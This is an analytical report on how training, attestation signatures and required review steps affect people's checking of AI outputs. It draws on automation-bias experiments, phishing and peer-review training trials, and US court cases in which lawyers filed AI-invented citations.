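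In an earlier experiment, Skitka had found that distrust alone did not stop people from following an aid's mistakes. Students estimated that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Lijo's model predicts that people who underestimate a system this much will check it more than is worthwhile. Something other than the students' opinion of the aid was limiting their checking, and an obvious candidate is that they had to steer at the same time.

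Skitka reports no count of correct directives that the trained students ignored, so the price of the improvement in commission errors is unknown.

### Letting trainees meet the errors

There is better evidence for practice with real failures than for warnings, though most of it comes from one research group and one piece of software. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but has to click on each one to see it. The software records the clicks, so the researchers can measure checking directly.

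Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people work with this aid. Some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Afterwards, those who had seen the failures checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis. Participants who followed false advice tended to be those who checked least. The researchers concluded that exposure to failures reduces complacency, meaning insufficient checking, but may not eliminate it. With so few participants, the study provides much better evidence that this exposure led to fuller checking than that it reduced the number of wrong diagnoses people accepted.

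A companion experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), shows how specific the lesson can be. This time, the failures in training were missed alarms. For half of the 23 engineering students, the aid overlooked two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback after each practice unit to make sure they noticed. The other half practised with a perfect aid but were told that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed a fault after nine correct alarms, missed another later, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

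At the first missed alarm, 80% of the students who had received only the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The difference is very large, but each group had only about ten people. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one failure had apparently taught the untrained students as much as the training had taught the others.

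Neither group was prepared for the wrong diagnosis at the end, and about three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost equal proportions in each group. The students who had learned to watch for missed alarms did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly than the other students did. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function of a system. If the same holds for AI outputs, a lawyer who has practised on briefs with invented cases may learn to check that each case exists but still not check whether it supports the argument.

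A larger experiment provides the best evidence that people accept fewer errors after seeing an early failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, told 88 engineering students that a diagnostic aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should always check its diagnoses. Half of the students then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. The aid later gave every student a wrong diagnosis, after either five or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, the students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the relevant information for each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others.

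This experiment is also one of the few to offer evidence on how long training effects last. Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and partly recovered as the aid kept getting things right. The fuller checking did not decline over the two hours, and it didn't take detectably longer despite the extra clicks. Two hours is still very short compared with the year that often separates compulsory courses. Reichenbach and colleagues measured automation bias by the wrong diagnoses that people accepted, so their main result doesn't show whether some students also became readier to reject correct ones.

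Manzey's later review with Raja Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. A fall from nine errors to two, or from 3.84 to 2.59, is useful, but not enough for an organisation that relies on its reviewers to catch nearly everything.

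Some teachers now combine information with practice. In a pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with an AI chatbot in a web application. The Berlin results suggest that the exercise matters more than the lecture, as long as the chatbot makes the kinds of mistakes the students will later have to catch.

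### Skill in the task and skill with the tool

A reviewer who can't do the task is unlikely to find a subtle error, however suspicious she is. But the Berlin experiments also show that task skill is not enough. Reichenbach and colleagues spent about four hours teaching students to identify seven faults by hand, then tested them for 45 minutes on another day. Only those who passed took part. All 88 participants could therefore diagnose these faults without the aid, but eleven still accepted its wrong diagnosis.

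Five of those eleven had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong. When the researchers questioned the participants afterwards, four of the five seemed to have clicked through the readings without properly taking them in, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". More task training might not help here, because these students knew what to look at and looked at it. Judging review by activity would also miss the problem, because a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check.

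Training in the tool can even do harm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. About half of the consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. These consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend a strategy to a company's chief executive. The spreadsheet alone suggested a plausible but wrong answer, and the interviews contained the clues needed to correct it.

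About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 alone and only about 60% of those who also received training in the form of a prompting overview.

The last ten points could be partly due to chance, because each group had only about 125 people. The fall from 84% is much firmer. The overview also taught consultants how to get more out of the tool, which shouldn't be expected to make them better at doubting it. It may have persuaded some of them that a careful prompt was enough, but the experiment can't confirm this because it measured their answers, not their checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) accordingly lists the experiment's outcome as reliance on the AI, not verification, in a table of similar experiments.

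Many "AI training" programmes consist largely of prompting advice. Such a course may well make staff more productive on tasks the system does well. But an employer who also counts it as preparation for oversight is relying on an effect that the consultants' experiment did not find, and it may have found the opposite.

### What happened to compulsory training elsewhere

Trials of training for people who review AI outputs are rare and short, so older tests of training for other kinds of checking are useful. Scientific peer review is a close parallel because reviewers look for errors in somebody else's manuscript and decide whether it should go further, usually without pay and with little risk to themselves if they miss something.

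In a 2023 Cochrane review, *Reviewer training for improving grant and journal peer review*, Jan-Ole Hesselberg and colleagues collected ten randomised trials. They estimated that training helps reviewers find 0.55 more errors per paper (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90), but rated this evidence as low-certainty because it came from one trial with 418 reviewers. In the same trial, training raised others' ratings of review quality by an estimated 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero.

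Sara Schroter and colleagues published that trial in the *BMJ* in 2004. They inserted nine major errors into each of several papers and sent these to reviewers who had taken a workshop, studied a self-teaching package or received no training. Shortly after training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. Both forms of training helped, but even the better group missed nearly six of the nine errors. Six months later, the researchers could no longer detect a benefit.

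The trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, in 92% and 84% of cases, compared with 76% for untrained reviewers. Rejection was reasonable for papers with nine major errors. But the test included no sound papers, so we can't tell whether training made the reviewers more perceptive or just harsher. They spent no more time on each paper than the untrained reviewers, which suggests the training changed what they looked for.

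Training against phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that imitates a trustworthy sender, has been tested on a much larger scale. Employees have to pick out a few dangerous messages among many harmless ones while doing other work. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months. The employees received ten simulated phishing emails. Those who clicked on the link saw a training page with randomly assigned content, except for a control group, which saw no training.

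Across all ten campaigns, the trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. The employees also had to take a yearly cybersecurity course, but Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had finished it and how likely they were to click. If the course had worked at first and its effect had then faded, people who had just finished it should have clicked less often, so either the effect disappeared almost at once or there was little to begin with. This comparison was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the 1.7-point difference.

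These results seem to conflict with the Berlin experiments, because the phishing page also confronts people with their own mistake. One difference is that the employees paid less attention. In about three-quarters of cases, they spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. The Berlin students had hours of paid practice, and in the missed-alarm experiment the researchers made sure they noticed each failure. Employees who completed an interactive version of the phishing lesson were about 19% less likely to fall for later emails, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

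The same idea can have a large effect when trainees practise under supervision in a laboratory and a tiny one when a pop-up interrupts their work, so an organisation that uses the pop-up shouldn't expect the laboratory result.

### A randomised trial of AI literacy

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to AI-literacy training or a comparison group. About half took an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model, and the others watched an eleven-minute video on the history of AI. In the tutorial, participants predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose between responses to earn a reward, which are simplified versions of the stages of training a language model. Everyone then interacted with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no good reason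 or book a particular hotel.

People who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for the video group. The tutorial group's odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, with a confidence interval of 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, which again suggests that lower trust alone doesn't explain who resists persuasion.

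Fan and colleagues measured resistance to persuasion rather than the ability to find errors, and they tested people straight after the lesson. Their trial is more helpful on excess distrust, because it included requests that a sensible person might accept. The trained group agreed less often in all three situations, including the appeal for Save the Children. The researchers point to signs that people could still tell good requests from bad ones. Among those who paid, trained people gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that requested money for nothing ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the training had changed who refused, so they are not a fair comparison of the two groups.

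### When more suspicion makes review worse

If training makes reviewers more suspicious, the false corrections that result matter more when a larger share of outputs is right. Suppose a course raises the share of errors a reviewer catches from 50% to 70%, but also raises the share of right outputs she wrongly changes from 0.5% to 2.5%. Among 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, she now catches 10 more errors and makes 19 more false corrections. The course has helped if a missed error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a false correction.

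Suppose instead that only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. If the course has the same effect on the reviewer, it prevents two missed errors and adds about 20 false corrections. A missed error would have to be about ten times as harmful as a false correction to justify the course. General suspicion therefore becomes a worse thing to teach as AI systems improve. Teaching reviewers where a system tends to fail keeps more of its value, because they can use that knowledge and still leave most of the correct outputs unchanged.

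Early failures may carry the same risk. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten images because a bad first impression can change how people treat a system later. They cite studies in which seeing an AI fail early made people less likely to follow its advice, and others in which people became too reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it err. A trainer who packs an hour's practice with errors to show trainees enough of them could therefore leave them badly overestimating how often the system fails. Telling them the true rate afterwards might correct this, though students in Vicente and Matute's experiment who had read an accuracy figure gave worse estimates than those who hadn't.

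## Sign-offs and attestation checkboxes

Most courses end weeks or months before a trainee next encounters a wrong output, whereas reviewers see an attestation just as they approve an output. An attestation is also usually cheaper than a course, because ticking a box takes a few seconds and software can enforce it.

### How a signature could improve a check

The statement above the signature can remind a tired reviewer to open the source document while she can still hold the output back. Having to sign can also commit her to checking, because she may feel like a liar if she signs without doing it. And her signature can make her liable, because she can't easily say afterwards that the check was someone else's job.

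The checkbox probably becomes less effective as a reminder and as a commitment with repetition. A reviewer who approves 80 outputs a day sees the same sentence 80 times, until ticking the box becomes a routine part of closing the window. If she ticks it once without checking the output and nothing happens, doing so again is easier. Liability may keep its effect longer, but only if somebody sometimes checks whether reviewers did the work they signed off on.

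Lijo's formulas show how much this comparison matters. The trained reviewer in the earlier example, who stood to lose 60 minutes from a missed error, would start to check only if the loss exceeded 110 minutes. Suppose a signature adds a penalty worth 2,000 minutes, about four working days, each time somebody traces a missed error to her. With the same box and wording, whether she checks depends on how often that happens. If people trace one missed error in 100, her expected loss rises to 80 minutes and she still doesn't check. If they trace one in 20, it rises to 160 minutes, she checks for two minutes, and the escaped-error rate falls from 5% to 3.3%. If they trace one in five, she checks for seven and a half minutes and the rate falls to 1.1%.

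### Experiments on signatures and oaths

For several years, the best-known finding about attestations was about where to put them on a form. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and one field experiment. In the laboratory, people reported on a mock tax form how many puzzles they had solved and what they had spent on travel, and the researchers paid them accordingly. The form included a statement beginning "I declare that I carefully examined this return", which is close to what a reviewer of AI outputs might sign. Fewer people cheated when they signed it at the top of the form than at the bottom.

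The field experiment involved 13,488 car insurance customers, who could gain by reporting low mileage. Collins recounts in *A default of disbelief* that those who signed at the top of the form reported driving 10.25% more than those who signed at the bottom. Governments took up the idea because moving a signature line costs very little.

The result did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people in total, none of which found a benefit from signing first. The 2012 paper's five authors all took part in the new one. Its last study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants. Signing at the top had originally lowered the number of puzzles people claimed to have solved by about one standard deviation, but the difference was close to zero in the repeat.

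Kristal and colleagues also found that, before the insurance experiment began, customers in the group that signed at the bottom had already driven about 75,000 miles on average, compared with about 60,000 in the other group. Random assignment of so many people should have made these averages nearly equal. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note by one of its authors in Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* (2023).

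This failure concerns only the position of the signature. Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about signing compared with not signing. They mention two experiments, one old and one new, that found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. In the new one, people reported the total of two rolls of a 12-sided die in exchange for lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13, and every group's average was higher. But an unpublished experiment by the original team had found less dishonesty with a signature at the top than with none, so the evidence on whether signing itself reduces dishonesty is thin and mixed.

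A much larger experiment tested honesty oaths instead of signature lines. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, compared 21 oaths with no oath among 21,506 participants from Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* adds that when and how people take an oath also matters.

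So a promise can change behaviour even without a threat of punishment, which supports using attestations. But an organisation that writes its own attestation can't assume its wording will work. Researchers had proposed and selected the oaths, and Zickfeld and colleagues report that neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would be most effective.

### Lying for gain and not looking

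Participants in these experiments already knew how many puzzles they had solved or what tax they owed when they filled in the form, so an honest answer would have lost them some money but required no extra work. By contrast, a reviewer who ticks "I have checked this" without having done so has to go back and spend ten minutes on the output to make the statement true.

The reviewer may also believe that the attestation is already true. "Checked" can mean that she read the text, that a colleague looked at it, or that she compared every figure with its source. Five of the Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have exposed it, and they could have honestly signed an attestation. An oath might make people more honest about whether they looked, but it doesn't help someone who looked and missed the error.

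If a reviewer who hasn't checked an output can only tick the box or leave it in her queue, being honest slows her down and her employer learns nothing. A third option, "approved without a full check", would at least record how often reviewers skip the check, provided they don't expect to be punished for choosing it.

In court cases, outright lies often come after the mistake. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a US government lawyer who filed a document with fabricated quotations. He said he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not disclose that he had used an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour in giving this explanation. Honesty oaths seem more relevant to such explanations than to the original failure to read the cases.

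### Lawyers already sign what they file

Courts are a good place to study the effects of attestation because American lawyers had to attest to their filings long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules of civil procedure, and similar rules in many state courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote in her order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that the signature is "not a procedural formality" but a certification to the court. Lawyers know how to look up a case, and they can lose money and reputation if they don't, so the usual explanations for weak checking in experiments, such as hypothetical pupils and tiny rewards, don't apply to them.

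Invented citations still reach courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in filings, mostly fake citations. It had an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal-data company Vaquill (2026) reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

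More of the American entries involve people representing themselves (885) than lawyers (587), but by Vaquill's count, entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Charlotin includes warnings and orders to explain as well as punishments, and only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers are flagged for a professional sanction. The rise may have stopped. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research that found fewer cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

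On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court with inaccurate citations, some of which AI had invented. A senior partner then wrote to the judge to apologise. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, reproduces the substance of his letter in *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm*.

According to the letter, the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI, and the firm tracks and verifies completion. The modules include repeated warnings about invented cases and false quotations, accounts of what has happened to other lawyers who filed them, and the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Firm policy and the office manual both require lawyers to verify AI output independently. The firm also has a separate process for reviewing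 legal citations, whether or not anyone has used AI.

None of this stopped the errors. The partner wrote that people preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had then missed the invented citations. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm representing other parties in the case, found them. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* counts roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related documents, including wrong volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases.

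The citation review also missed mistakes that the firm attributes at least partly to manual error. This suggests that the weakness was in the checking, and not only in what lawyers knew about AI. A third training module about hallucinations would not obviously have helped a reviewer who was also missing ordinary mistakes. The letter doesn't say how long the citation review took, who did it or whether the urgency of the motion shortened it. Those details would be more useful to another firm than the training record. The letter does say the firm is considering improvements to its training and review.

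### An expert who did not check

The Delaware order mentioned above concerns a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger who chaired its AI subcommittee. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) summarises the final decision of 13 November 2026. The firm had adopted a policy in July 2025 requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy and completeness. More than 200 of its employees had completed an accredited ethics course by January 2026. That month, the partner filed a brief containing fabricated quotations and false accounts of real cases.

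The lawyer had drafted parts of the filing with an AI tool he was piloting, which the firm had not approved for general use. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and he signed the filing without verifying them himself. The court ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine personally. It did not order more training, because he had completed several courses on generative AI and led the firm's own training.

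When opposing counsel pointed out the false quotations, he filed a corrected brief the next day. Will found that it removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He left these descriptions in even though he knew by then that this document contained several mistakes and no longer had to estimate how often AI makes them.

A Louisiana lawyer made a similar choice. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the lawyer's first draft, which the chatbot Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course about AI in legal practice. These two cases fit poorly with the idea that reviewers skip checks mainly because they underestimate the error rate,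 since both men had fresh proof of errors in the document. They may have thought that removing the visible errors was enough, or they may have been short of time.

### When several people sign

Adding signatures can weaken a check if each signer relies on the others. In a Kansas patent case from February 2026, five lawyers signed two filings with invented or misdescribed authorities, and all five admitted that they had not verified them. According to National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*, one lawyer had used ChatGPT and meant to check the citations but never did. His partners signed without reading the filing, the associate made a few changes but was not told to check the citations, and the local lawyer skimmed it and relied on the others.

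An Illinois case shows the same problem from the drafter's side. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers who used ChatGPT and cited an invented case in a brief. She said she knew other partners, including the lead lawyer, would review her work. The lead lawyer said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review.

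The Illinois firm once required its leadership and IT department to approve any use of AI in a brief. By the time of the mistake, it had replaced that rule with an instruction to review AI output "meticulously". The drafter had published an article on the dangers of unverified AI. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000.

Two reviewers can miss more errors than one if each relies on the other. Suppose two lawyers would each catch 80% of errors alone, and their misses are unrelated. If both stay that careful, only 4% of errors get past them. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 40%, then 36% get through, compared with 20% for one careful lawyer working alone.

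The same risk applies to a rule that a senior engineer must sign off code that junior colleagues write with AI. This rule goes further than an attestation because it adds a second person, who may know the system better. But the juniors may hand in rougher code, and the senior engineer may assume that they have dealt with the details. To find out whether the rule helps, a company would have to compare how many faults the juniors and the senior engineer each catch before and after it is introduced, and measure how many hours the approvals take. A log of approvals would not show how carefully anyone had checked the code.

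### Court rules that require a certificate

Some courts have responded by requiring a more specific attestation. In April 2025, Vice Chancellor Will ordered a litigant without a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to any later filing he prepared with generative AI. He had to name the tool, identify the passages it had created, and confirm that a human had reviewed them, that every citation was accurate and that each authority supported the point he cited it for. Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025) reports that he had earlier insisted, wrongly, that he had confirmed all the citations in his motion. The order therefore asked for a fuller version of an assurance that had already proved false.

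A rule change described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification duty on one firm it had sanctioned, according to Vaquill. The Fifth Circuit considered a general rule but decided against it.

The argument for a separate certificate is that it specifies what the signer must check. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer can persuade himself that a paralegal's check was one. A statement that each case exists and supports the argument is harder to misunderstand. It also works better as a reminder, because it names the two things to check. The argument against is that the duty already exists, and a lawyer who signs a filing without reading it can also sign the certificate without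 reading it.

In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that rules requiring lawyers to label AI-assisted text will soon be useless, because AI is entering nearly all the software that lawyers use and every filing would need the label. A judge could then no longer use the label to decide which briefs to check first. A certificate that the citations are real avoids this problem because it is informative whatever tool the lawyer used.

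A certificate might matter more if courts routinely compared it with the filing. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that, in a test, a system built on GPT-5 caught all the non-existent citations and 84.0% of the passages that misrepresented what a source said. If a court ran such a program on every brief, a lawyer who certified an invented case could expect somebody to notice. About one misrepresentation in six would still get through, and court staff would have to deal with any false alarms. A firm could also run the program before filing, which would remove many errors with or without a certificate.

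### Why the court cases don't measure the effect

These cases show that training, a signature and a citation review can all be in place and still fail, but not how often that happens. Nobody counts the filings that lawyers prepare with AI and check properly, so Charlotin's database can't provide an error rate. If American lawyers had filed 10,000 AI-assisted documents, 587 entries would mean that almost 6% had led to a court decision about false content. If they had filed a million, the rate would be less than 0.1%.

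These cases lack a comparison group, as did the trial of AI-trained physicians. Sullivan & Cromwell's training may have prevented many bad filings before April 2026, or none. To find out, someone would have to compare the firm with similar firms that use AI as much but train their lawyers less. The best-known cases are also a skewed sample, because a mistake by a firm with an elaborate AI policy makes a better story than one by a firm with no policy. The database includes only errors that a court discussed, so it omits false citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, which are the kind of error that a good review most needs to catch.

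The number of cases could grow even if signatures still work, because lawyers are using AI more and judges and opponents now know what to look for. An organisation could test attestation more cleanly in its own review queue by showing it to a random half of its reviewers, planting errors in the outputs both groups review, and counting the missed errors and false corrections in each group.

### Responsibility without better checking

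Even if signatures never improved checking, there would still be an argument for them, because they give the injured side someone to hold to account and stop senior people from passing the blame to junior ones. Without a signature, an error that passes through a drafter, an assistant, a paralegal and two partners can end up as nobody's fault. In Delaware, the partner's first letter blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, and the court could reject this because he had signed. In Kansas, the partners who had not read the filing could not escape responsibility by saying so.

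This is a good argument for signatures in court, where a lawyer can refuse to sign or ask for more time, but it is weaker if the signer has little control over the work. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports a federal case in which a local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken the rules but fined only the colleagues, $3,000 each. A judge can consider such circumstances, but an automatic log of who ticked which box doesn't record how much time the reviewer had.

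Attestations and training records also protect the organisation. In the Delaware case, the firm would normally have shared responsibility for the partner's violation, but Legal 500 reports that the court spared it because it had a clear policy and had trained its staff. Brinsa writes, "The training protected the firm. It didn't protect the brief." Treating the firm this way is reasonable, because courts want to encourage firms to adopt sensible rules. But it means an employer can benefit from a signed statement even if the escaped-error rate doesn't fall. If a reviewer's quota leaves her thirty seconds per output and she has to tick a box to confirm that she checked each one, her signature may shift the blame to her for errors she could have found only if her employer had given her more time.

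## Checklists and required steps in the review itself

A reviewer can sign off on a check she hasn't done. Whether a required step is harder to fake depends on what the software makes her do before it releases the output.

### Producing a check and recording one

Some review steps are hard to complete without looking at the evidence. For example, a lawyer who has to paste in the sentence of a judgment that supports each citation must first open the judgment. Other steps only leave a record, such as a "sources verified" box that a reviewer can tick in a second without verifying anything. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine how a reviewer in a hurry would complete the step.

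| Required step | How a reviewer in a hurry could get through it | Which decisions take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Tick "I compared the figures with the source" | Tick it without comparing them | Approvals, by a second |
| Open the source before the "approve" button works | Open it and close it again | Approvals, by a few seconds |
| Enter her own answer before seeing the AI's | Guess | All |
| Answer a question about the evidence, such as how many of a pupil's five answers are right | Guess | All |
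| Write a reason for rejecting the output | Accept the output | Rejections only |

Even the better steps guarantee less than they seem to, since the Berlin students looked and still missed what was there. But others can at least compare a reviewer's guess with the right answer, whereas a ticked box doesn't show whether the reviewer checked anything.

The last row has a different problem. Reviewers can skip the step by accepting the output, so the rule makes accepting the easier choice.

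### When only rejection takes extra work

Employers often have good reasons for requiring extra work only on rejections. Somebody has to supply the right answer, developers want to know what went wrong, and reviewers spend less time overall than if every output required the extra work. Reviewer C in the first table of this report rejected 100 of 1,000 outputs, so a two-minute form would take her a little over three hours if she filled it in only for rejections, compared with about 33 hours if she filled it in for every output.

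Suppose, though, that a reviewer loses 60 minutes on average if she accepts a wrong output, and that rejecting an output takes three minutes. Leaving aside any harm from false corrections, she should reject whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 5%. If a longer form raises the time to twelve minutes, she should reject only above 20%. She will then accept some wrong outputs that she had doubts about, and also some right ones that she would have changed needlessly. The longer form may also discourage her from looking for errors, since in Lijo's model finding an error is less worthwhile when the repair takes longer.

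### Ten emissions tables and 2,784 reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of burden on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain, such as business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

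They varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a statement as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three statements were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants read beforehand that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four statements were wrong and three were right for everyone.

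Participants who had to enter the correct figure marked fewer statements as incorrect. They missed more errors but made fewer false corrections. They got 68% of decisions right, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark the statement, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, the reduction in false corrections must have been larger than the increase in missed errors, by roughly one decision for every seven participants.

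Beck and colleagues then ran a regression that controlled for participants' sex, age, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. It again showed fewer corrections and fewer false corrections with the requirement, but no difference in accuracy. They do not mention a rise in missed errors when describing the regression, so the evidence for that rise comes mainly from the simpler comparison.

The abstract is misleading because it reports that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but omits the drop in false corrections. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that the requirement made review worse. The full results show a trade-off, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm each mistake does.

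To see how much the error rate matters, suppose the requirement raised the share of errors people missed by 3 percentage points and lowered the share of correct statements they rejected by 9. These figures are invented, but they would produce the two-point gain in accuracy. In a queue of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, people would miss about 1.5 more errors and make about 86 fewer false corrections. The requirement would do more harm than good only if a missed error were more than 57 times as harmful as a false correction.

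I wouldn't expect such a lopsided result in a real queue, because false corrections were unusually easy to make in this experiment. On one table, the suggested figure was technically right, but participants had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly. Professionals who know the rules would make fewer false corrections to begin with.

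The requirement may have reduced false corrections partly by making participants check their own judgement. A participant who thinks 533 is wrong has to search the table for a better figure, and may find that 533 was right. Or she may accept it to save time. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the same field made rejecting a statement more work and prompted a second look. A useful follow-up would have everyone enter the figure they found, including those who accept the statement. Beck and colleagues instead suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody makes extra work for herself by spotting an error.

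In Beck and colleagues' study, three wrong statements at the start made no meaningful difference to how participants reviewed the next seven tables. In Berlin, by contrast, an early failure of the diagnostic aid led students to check more and accept fewer wrong diagnoses. One of the many differences between the settings may be that people who accepted the early wrong figures never learned of the errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change, or that they may have judged every table afresh.

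The type of error mattered much more than any of the three variations. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Making people enter a figure can't help much with errors of this last kind if they don't know which figure the rules require.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also made more false corrections. The study didn't assign these attitudes at random, so the result doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would make them more accurate.

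### Why the bonus may have failed

The bonus did not improve accuracy. Participants who could win it made slightly more corrections, including false ones, but the differences were too small to matter.

Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying as hard as they could, and were limited more by the difficulty of the tables than by their motivation. Some wrote to say they enjoyed the work, and many spent longer on each table than the researchers expected. The bonus may also have been too small, or have seemed out of reach because only one person in ten would get it.

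The last two explanations are plausible. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus had an expected value of 7.5 pence, on top of a fixed payment of £1.95. Several more minutes of checking would have been poorly paid even if they had doubled that chance. The result is a good reason not to expect much from small prizes, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a missed error seriously affected a reviewer's pay.

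### On-screen cues for trained physicians

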